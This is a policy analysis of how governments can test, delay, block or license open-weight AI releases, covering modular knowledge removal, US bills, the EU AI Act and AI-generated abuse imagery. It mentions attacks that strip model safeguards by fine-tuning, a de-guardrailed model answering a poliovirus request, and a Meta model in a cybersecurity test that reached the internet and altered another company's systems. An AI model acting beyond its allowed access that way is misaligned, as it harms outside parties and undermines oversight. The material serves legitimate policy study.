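Filtering produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants to sell a full version to trusted laboratories and publish a safer one has to train twice. AE Studio, a software company, worked with Anthropic on a way to avoid the second training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, and the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Virology knowledge therefore collects in that module, and the developer can delete the module before publishing the weights.

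The researchers measured the effect with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. In a trial with children's stories, the ratio was 0.99 for a topic they kept and 0.61 for one they removed, compared with 0.65 when they instead filtered the second topic out of the training data. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, scientific papers and code, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. In further trials with models of up to 5 billion parameters, the separation improved with model size.

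The modules' one clear advantage over filtering was that they worked better with incomplete labels. When the researchers labelled only half the training data by subject, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Labels on web-scale data will always be incomplete, so this result could matter more in practice than those with perfect labels.

However, the simulated attacker had only about 0.5 million tokens, hundreds of times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to restore some of the knowledge, as it does with filtering. They also haven't tested how the modules are affected by the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says none of the company's production models use the method. The method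 is a promising way to offer two versions of a model, but a regulator shouldn't yet accept it as proof that the public version is safe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of open-weight safeguards as a key gap in the evidence. The later studies narrow that gap a little, mostly by showing how few resources the attacks require on small models.

### The marginal-risk argument

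Developers often defend a release by saying that its marginal risk is low, because people can already download something just as dangerous. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases.

The argument is sound for a single release but can fail over a series, because each release raises the standard of comparison for the next. Suppose a regulator allows any model whose success rate at breaking into test networks is at most five percentage points above that of the best open model. If the best open model succeeds 10% of the time and developers release four models a year, each five points better than the last, the rate would reach 50% in two years without anyone breaking the rule. Something like this has already happened in hacking, where GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out within about five months, each more capable than the last.

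Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's comparison "a moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Under a pure marginal-risk rule, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, because its release makes the next one appear to add little risk.

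A regulator can prevent this gradual increase by combining two limits. One limits the increase over existing models, measured from a baseline that stays fixed for, say, a year. The other is an absolute ceiling on capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. A developer whose model crossed the ceiling would have to keep the weights private even if the increase over existing models were small.

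A ceiling matters a great deal for the first model to cross it. Once that model has been published, other developers could object that the ceiling is pointless. They would mostly be right, and a regulator that still enforced it would be punishing the second developer for what the first one did. But a second release can add risk that test scores don't capture, because two models with the same score may differ in how much they cost to run or how easily people can adapt them.

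A deeper disagreement is over whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. AI Frontiers wants restrictions only where there is confident evidence of harm, and argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend for hacking now that Britain's cyber agency has linked cheap open models to faster attacks. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, including its own, and said the tests should settle whether open ones pose more risk. Anthropic competes with open models but opposes banning them.

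How much added risk regulators should accept depends largely on how quickly defenders can respond. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so some extra hacking ability may be tolerable if defenders get it first. Anthropic points out that developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Regulators should therefore accept less added risk in biology than in hacking, even when the test scores look equally modest.

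### Options between open and closed

After a worrying test result, a developer has options between publishing the weights and withholding them entirely. Özcan and colleagues, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that this is safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. A model above a danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, and some models might never be open. They leave the thresholds to government institutes and specialists in fields like biosecurity. That is reasonable, but setting the thresholds is the most difficult part of the scheme, and it has yet to be done.

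In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and watches how people use it before releasing the weights. This works only if someone tests the model during this period and the developer is willing to change its plans. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in time, but the British institute's results for K3.1 Pro appeared nearly five weeks after the weights were released. A regulator that relies on staged release should make the final stage depend on completing the tests rather than on a set date.

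Gated access means giving the weights only to people the developer has checked. Özcan and colleagues compare it to UK Biobank, which shares sensitive medical data with approved researchers. But a single leak turns gated access into open release. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved applicants in 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. A sandbox is safer because researchers run experiments on the developer's machines without receiving the weights, but they lose the independence and privacy that make open models valuable.

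*Open Technical Problems* discusses a compromise in which users download most of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Such a model runs slowly because its two parts must constantly exchange data, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

A delay lengthens the head start that defenders already get from the gap between closed and open models. For hacking, a few months could be enough to find and repair many flaws, provided that the people who maintain important software have access to the closed models and money for the work. The same delay would help much less against biological threats. Delays also have a commercial cost, since a six-month-old open model attracts fewer users. AI Frontiers objects that keeping open models permanently behind would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". A fixed delay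 for a specific danger is easier to justify than a permanent gap.

The developer can also publish a smaller model and keep the larger one closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss two days before launching GPT-5, a more capable closed model. A smaller model usually has less dangerous knowledge, but more people can run and modify it. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need so much hardware and expertise that mainly well-resourced attackers can misuse them. The developer therefore needs to run a separate tampering test on the smaller model instead of assuming it is safer.

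### What technical standards supply

Standards bodies can give developers a common way to measure risk, so that two companies that report "no significant risk" mean the same thing, though they can't decide how much risk a society should accept. The work most relevant to pre-release testing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part. NIST's draft AI 800-1, on misuse of advanced models, recommends that developers anticipate threats, measure the risk before deployment and consider how much the model adds to what is already available. It also recommends particular care with open weights.

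| Body | Work | Milestone | Use for open-weight testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI 800-1, on misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | Closest to the steps above, but voluntary |
| NIST and CAISI | AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 | Helps make test scores comparable |
| ISO/IEC | 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Published December 2023 | Checks a company's procedures, not its models |
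| CEN-CENELEC | Standards for the EU AI Act | European Commission's request, 2023 | Mainly for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| ETSI | TS 104 223, on the security of AI systems | Published April 2025 | Protects systems from attack more than it limits misuse |
| China's national standards | GB/T 45654, on generative AI services | In effect since November 2025 | Written for public services, not downloaded weights |

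None of these documents contains a complete tampering test with a pass mark. Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal international standards but consider the process too slow for AI, so they want government institutes to publish thresholds and test methods in the meantime. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still found no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They report that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together on disclosing risks and defining prohibited uses. That would help honest users, but developers would still have no criterion for when to keep the weights private.

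A standard for tampering tests would need to specify at least the attacker's budget and data, the measure of success, the number of attempts and the models for comparison. These details matter because, in the studies of filtering, researchers could report that the same kind of safeguard survived 0.1 million tokens or 300 million, depending on what they measured.

A voluntary standard gains legal weight when a law refers to it. Under the EU AI Act, if the European Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Providers that comply in another way must prove it themselves. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, providers can use the Code of Practice to help show compliance, but following it does not create the same automatic presumption.

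California takes a less direct route, requiring large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. The law doesn't require any particular standard, but a developer's promise to follow one is enforceable, like the rest of its framework. Governments can also require a standard in their contracts, which would affect developers that want government customers even where no AI law applies.

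## Legal powers to require tests and stop a release

A developer can run a thorough tampering test, get an alarming result and publish the weights anyway, unless someone has the legal power to stop the release. From weakest to strongest, a government's options are to offer a voluntary review, require tests, require notice and a waiting period, block a particular release, or forbid any release without a licence.

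A regulator can still use these powers after a hosted model launches, because the developer can restrict access to it. With open weights, the regulator has to act before the upload, which can leave little time. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after it first offered the model on its own services, and AISI published its hacking results for the model 46 days after that first offer. Moonshot is in Beijing, but an American or European developer could follow the same schedule.

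### The American voluntary review

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet, because it saw too little evidence that their marginal risk justified limits. It recommended that the government monitor the models and build the capacity to collect evidence and act on it later. This advice suited the models of 2024, but monitoring only helps if the government acts quickly once the evidence changes.

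President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework. Developers of the most advanced models could give the government access up to 30 days before release, so that it could test the models for cybersecurity risks. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Developers have found it hard to refuse government requests to limit a release. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this formalised a practice of government approval. Such pressure can work on a hosted model because the company can widen access gradually. A developer that gives the weights to a few partners risks a leak,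 and it can't reverse a general release.

The framework at first exempted open-weight models. Administration officials briefed technology companies on it on 4 August, and three unnamed people told Politico that it would exempt them (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption followed a lobbying campaign. Nvidia had organised an open letter against restricting open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed it some days after it came out, according to Masnick, a writer at the technology site Techdirt. Anthropic didn't sign it.

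Nine days after the briefing, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. That would be a better rule, but its effect would depend on how officials define the frontier. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open model that trails them by a few months might never qualify, even if it is very good at hacking.

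Outsiders can't check which version applies because the White House finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. A start-up about to release a powerful model therefore can't look up whether the government expects to see it first.

The president and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since signed a separate safety accord, dated 29 September. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and to hire an outside auditor, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety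 Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and has no penalties for missed deadlines. All the signers except Anthropic have published some open weights, but Amazon, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab did not sign.

Another concern is whether the government's testers are independent. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This matters less while CAISI only publishes evaluations, but if its findings could delay a release, the White House might use them to favour some developers over others.

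### Whether reviewing open models is futile

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best-developed case against the exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that publishing weights is a separate business decision that doesn't reduce a developer's duty to make its model reasonably safe.

During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test version 1.2 less rigorously than version 1.1 just because anyone will be able to download it.

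A common objection is that reviewing open models is futile because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy gives a supporting example in which Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, told an open-weight Chinese model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to exempt closed models from review.

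That reply is only partly convincing. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model can screen their training data and close their accounts, but nobody can do that for a downloaded copy. A better reply is that a review doesn't have to rely on safeguards. The tester can remove them first and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the result is informative even if every user later removes the safeguards.

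A review needs some way to keep models that fail it off the market, and the second version of the objection is that a ban can't be enforced against everyone. The journalist Tony Peng argues that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this with the argument that gun bans disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some people break the law. Most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and a US ban can cover both.

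MacCarthy's argument is strongest for very large models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 3 terabytes, so running it requires at least 16 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, and a cloud company can refuse to rent it to them. But a well-funded group could use a provider in another country, and a compressed or smaller model may run on much cheaper equipment. A ban would greatly reduce ordinary use, and probably casual misuse, but wouldn't reliably stop the few people who could do the most damage.

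The objection is much weaker before publication, when one company holds the weights and a single order can stop the release. Even then, a foreign developer may soon publish an equivalent model, in which case the order only gives defenders more time.

### Mandatory tests and waiting periods

Under a testing mandate, the developer can no longer decline the review. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such a mandate in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers above a compute threshold would have to join it before putting their models on the market.

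The law should require developers of open-weight models to give the tester the exact files they intend to publish, along with their hash. Otherwise, a developer could submit one version and publish another. The law should also require tampering tests. The regulator needs the power to act on the results, because without it a developer could publish a model even after a damning report.

A waiting period gives the tester time to finish. Under US merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. The developer of an open-weight model would similarly notify the regulator, hand over the weights and keep them private until the period ended.

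The main difficulty is deciding what happens if the regulator doesn't finish testing a model by the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for mandatory testing that would allow a release once the deadline passed, because the requirement would then work only if CAISI could keep up. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. For open-weight models, the number of developers may be higher, because those well below the frontier can also publish models dangerous enough to test.

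If the law had required Moonshot to wait 30 days from 23 October, the period would have ended on 22 November, 16 days before AISI published its results. AISI presumably knew the results earlier, so the comparison is rough, but 30 days leaves little spare time for cyber-range tests, tampering tests and a decision. A workable rule would pause the waiting period while the regulator waited for information and restart it if the developer changed the weights. Regulators could ask for a longer period for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

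### Orders that block a release

A blocking power lets the government stop a particular model without restricting others. The most detailed public text for such a power is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among the first cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

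According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would require a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

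These limits protect developers from arbitrary orders, but they suit hosted models better. The Secretary can issue a new order if one against a hosted model lapses and the model turns out to be dangerous. But when an order against publishing weights lapses, the developer can upload them that day, and a new order would come too late. To keep the weights unpublished, the government would have to justify the restriction every 90 days without a gap.

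The Secretary also has to learn about the release in time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a developer publish its risk report at the same time as the model. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a government licence. The assessor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A start-up that published a frontier model wouldn't need an assessor, so the Secretary might first hear of a problem after thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

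Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be a crime. It is unclear how a court would count the days if a developer had already uploaded weights and could not take them back. If the violation continued for as long as copies circulated, 100 days would cost up to $1 billion. If it ended with the upload, the maximum might be $10 million, which a company could treat as a business expense. Legislators should specify in the bill when such a violation ends.

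Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would make it much harder to block a release. The government could act only if a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

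The department would then have to ask a federal court for an order (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects this to make them compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

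A court is a sensible check on a government that might use its powers against companies it dislikes. But a developer could publish open weights before the judge ruled. The draft would need a short automatic freeze on release once the department filed its petition, or at least a quick way to get a temporary order. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company's head of federal affairs called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough".

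Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft require an imminent risk, which is an awkward test for published weights. Someone may need months to modify a model and plan an attack with it, so the harm is rarely imminent on the day of release, even though that day may be the last chance to prevent it. FRONTIER defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one, and a court could read this to include a model that anyone will soon be able to misuse. A clearer test would be whether an irreversible release is imminent.

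American courts might also treat an order against publishing weights as a restriction on speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, which people can run but can't read in any ordinary sense. A narrow order based on evidence about one model would probably be easier to defend than a general ban.

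A Senate draft that Reuters reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

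### Licences

Under a licensing law, a developer can't publish a model until the regulator approves it, whereas a waiting period lets the release go ahead if the regulator does nothing. Licensing is the safest arrangement for an irreversible decision, and it doesn't depend on officials noticing the model in time.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a system for advanced models (Targeted News Service, 3 December). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models a few years ago.

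A regulator can attach continuing conditions to a hosted model's licence, such as monitoring for misuse, and can revoke the licence. With open weights, almost all the benefit of licensing comes from the first decision, whether to allow release. Revoking the licence later might stop the developer and law-abiding hosts from offering the model, but conditions on use would do little to restrain others who have a copy. The regulator should therefore license a specific set of weights, after tampering tests, and require a new application for each new version.

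Licences also have the biggest drawbacks. Large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays more easily than universities or start-ups can. Officials have reason to be cautious, because they get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. A licensing system also needs published criteria, which the current American review lacks. Licensing makes most sense for the few models near a capability ceiling, and would be excessive for the thousands of small models uploaded to Hugging Face.

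### How the federal bills treat open weights

By early December, Congress had several serious proposals, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues consider the three main ones to be MONITOR, the SAFE AI Act and the revised version of FRONTIER.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | State AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Licensed private assessors, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | Overrides them |
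| FRONTIER, revised | Private assessors | The government | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR | Private assessors | The government, by refusing approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary | Keeps stronger ones |
| Senate draft, September | Not reported | The government | Overrides them |
| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified private evaluators | A federal court | Overrides them |

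In July, Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft that preceded FRONTIER was the best federal framework yet proposed, but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The three main bills now leave stronger state laws in place.

FRONTIER's July text, like the state laws, counts publishing a model's weights as deploying it. The text also gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first hosted a model and later published its weights would then have to produce a second report, even if the weights hadn't changed. This is a good rule because publication changes the risk more than most technical updates do.

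The same text is less clear about marginal risk. It defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model gives weapons help that "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that an existing open model already makes such help available. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer couldn't use an earlier reckless release to justify its own. Congress should use the exclusion's wording in the definition too.

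People who modify someone else's model mostly fall outside FRONTIER. Its duties apply to developers that trained a frontier model with the required amount of computing, and its emergency orders are also directed at developers. Someone who only removes a model's refusals wouldn't qualify as a developer, nor would a site that shares models without training any. The bill therefore relies on the original developer to assess what others could do by modifying its model.

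Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rules for open weights in MONITOR, SAFE or the revised FRONTIER. A general duty to test or get approval before release would presumably cover publishing weights, and so would the blocking power in Anthropic's draft. How these bills treat modified versions would depend on whether they define a developer by computing power, as FRONTIER does.

SAFE is the strictest of the main bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would test models before internal or external use, and the models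 would have to meet government safety standards. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, and several generations of open models could come out in that time.

SAFE would give officials enough power to end open releases of frontier models, but wouldn't oblige them to do so. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' account of the draft describes a ban. The danger for open developers comes from the standards, which officials would write later. Many open models could meet a standard that limited what a model could do after tampering, but no open-weight model could meet one that required the developer to monitor use or switch the model off remotely. The sponsors could resolve this uncertainty by requiring the standards to focus on risk and to include a way for open-weight models to comply.

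In July, Masnick made a related complaint about Anthropic, which opposes a ban on open models but wants mandatory tests. The headline accused the company of wanting to ban "Everything That Makes Them Good". But a test that some open models can pass isn't a ban, so the complaint is fair only if the requirements conflict with openness itself.

Other proposals focus on making American open models more competitive. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls for a legal safe harbour for open weights, and Hedlin wants the government to make developing safer open models a national priority. These ideas are compatible with a legal power to block the release of the rare model that fails its tests.

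### The EU's duties and its power of recall

In the EU, a developer doesn't need a licence to release a model. It decides for itself whether to do so, and the European Commission checks whether it met its duties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

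The Code of Practice's safety chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the duties. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and applies safeguards. A template safety framework from METR (2025) is organised around the same steps. The developer must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the Code promise to release a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

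The chapter calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to take account of how they will release the model. Read strictly, this means an open-weight developer can't rely on refusals that someone can remove in minutes, and has to show that the model is acceptably safe without them. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a lenient developer could follow every step and still publish a dangerous model.

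If the Commission disagrees with a developer's judgement, it can demand information and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before making a request, it can also open a discussion with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding.

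If a developer has already launched a model as a hosted service, the Commission could restrict it before its weights are public, which would be the most effective use of this power for an open-weight model. But the Commission is unlikely to complete an investigation, an evaluation and a discussion in twelve days, and the Act has no general waiting period that would keep the weights private in the meantime.

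The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, and doesn't adapt the definitions to models. Withdrawal means preventing a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. To withdraw weights, a developer could delete its own download pages, ask sharing sites to remove their copies and stop offering the model as a service. Recall means getting a product back from the businesses and organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. This is difficult with open-weight models because the developer usually doesn't know who has a copy and can't disable it.

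A recall could still have some effect. The developer could publish a warning with the model's hash, contact the companies it knows are using the model and offer a safer replacement. A developer that checked users' identities before download, which the Commission allows under the open-source exemption, would have a list of people to contact. Businesses in the EU would have good reason to switch, especially if customers or insurers asked about the warning, but people who wanted to use the model for crime would ignore the recall.

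The Commission should explain in advance which of these steps it would accept as a recall. Otherwise, it might fine a developer for failing to retrieve files that nobody can retrieve, or accept the deletion of a single web page. A recall order would bind only the provider, so copies uploaded by other people would need separate action.

### Britain

Britain has no law that requires developers to submit frontier models for testing or lets a regulator stop a release because a model is too capable. AISI relies on developers' cooperation to test a model before its weights are published, and can download them like anyone else afterwards.

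Governments can test a model without legal power over its developer if the developer cooperates. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published it, although neither could have compelled a company in Beijing to take part. If they had found a much more serious danger, they could have warned Moonshot and the people who defend British networks, but they could not have ordered Moonshot to delay the release.

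## Illegal sexual images and other harmful content

Pre-release tests and blocking powers exist mainly to prevent rare disasters that very capable models might enable. By contrast, people already make sexual abuse images in large numbers with fairly modest models. Each image hurts a particular person, and the worst are illegal however they were made. Legislators have therefore relied more on criminal law and removal duties than on limits for frontier models.

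Compute thresholds would miss most of the models involved. Stability AI, the company behind the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train the first version. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, or about 1.04 × 10^14 operations per second, the total was

150,000 × 3,600 × (1.04 × 10^14) ≈ 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and the EU's systemic-risk threshold is nearly 180 times higher. Blocking a new image model wouldn't achieve much either, because people have been able to download adequate ones since 2022.

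### What is illegal and what is only harmful

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is subject to the strictest rules. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute it, including images made with AI, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. American law is narrower. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images that involved no real child. Federal law still covers altered images of an identifiable child, but if the child is invented, prosecutors generally have to prove that the image is obscene.

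Whether a sexual image of an adult is illegal depends on consent. In Britain, a fake nude of a woman is illegal if she didn't agree to it, but may be legal if she did. A filter can't separate the two cases because the image doesn't show whether she agreed.

Harmful text is mostly lawful. In most democracies, an adult can legally read and keep a good deal of it, including chatbot output that encourages an eating disorder or contains racist abuse. Regulators can put duties on the company that runs a chatbot, especially if children use it. With a downloaded text model, they can most practically regulate whoever builds a product on it. Britain's new act lets ministers extend online safety duties to AI services, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, but the power concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit serious offences. It doesn't obviously cover lawful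 text.

A few kinds of text are illegal to possess. Britain bans guides to abusing children, and the new act extends the ban to guides to making abuse images. The Scottish provision covers anything "in which information of any description is recorded". A prosecutor could conceivably argue that this includes a language model that can write such a guide, though the defence of having a legitimate reason should protect ordinary users.

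### How common the images are

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. These models can make fake images of real people, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model without changing its original weights. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

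The Oxford team then examined 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 depicted a particular real person, and 96% of those people were women. Such variants made up 18% of those examined on Civitai and 4% of those on Hugging Face. They became more common after Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

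A model of a real person isn't necessarily meant for making sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their figures show how easy it was to get the tools by the end of 2024, but not how many abusive images people made with them.

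The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to get child abuse images removed from the internet, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. AI-generated videos increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

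The amount of material has very likely grown, since AI videos went from almost none to thousands, but these numbers are a poor measure of how fast. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of images must therefore have fallen by about a third in 2025 before it jumped in 2026. The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

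Reports from victims have also risen. In the first half of 2026, children in the UK made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from open models, because a finished image rarely reveals which model produced it. The IWF mentions the wider availability of open-source video models when discussing the 2025 jump in videos, but doesn't estimate how many of the videos came from them. The indirect evidence is stronger. According to the government factsheet, offenders train off-the-shelf models on abuse images, or on pictures of a specific child, and sell the results. The IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.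 Making such a model requires either the weights or a company that fine-tunes models for customers without checking what they upload, so most of this trade probably relies on open models.

Closed models contribute too. People used Grok, the hosted AI tool on the social network X, to make sexualised edits of photos even though its weights were private. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) notes the public controversy over this early in 2026.

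### Laws against images, models and tools

| What the law targets | Britain | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or holding an AI abuse image of a child | Illegal | Illegal if a real child is identifiable, otherwise depends on obscenity law | Varies with national law |
| Making a fake intimate image of an adult | Illegal since 6 February 2026 | Outside the Take It Down Act unless someone publishes it or threatens to | Varies with national law |
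| A model built to make child abuse images | Offence enacted April 2026, not in force by late August | Outside the Take It Down Act | Ban on such AI systems since 2 December 2026 |
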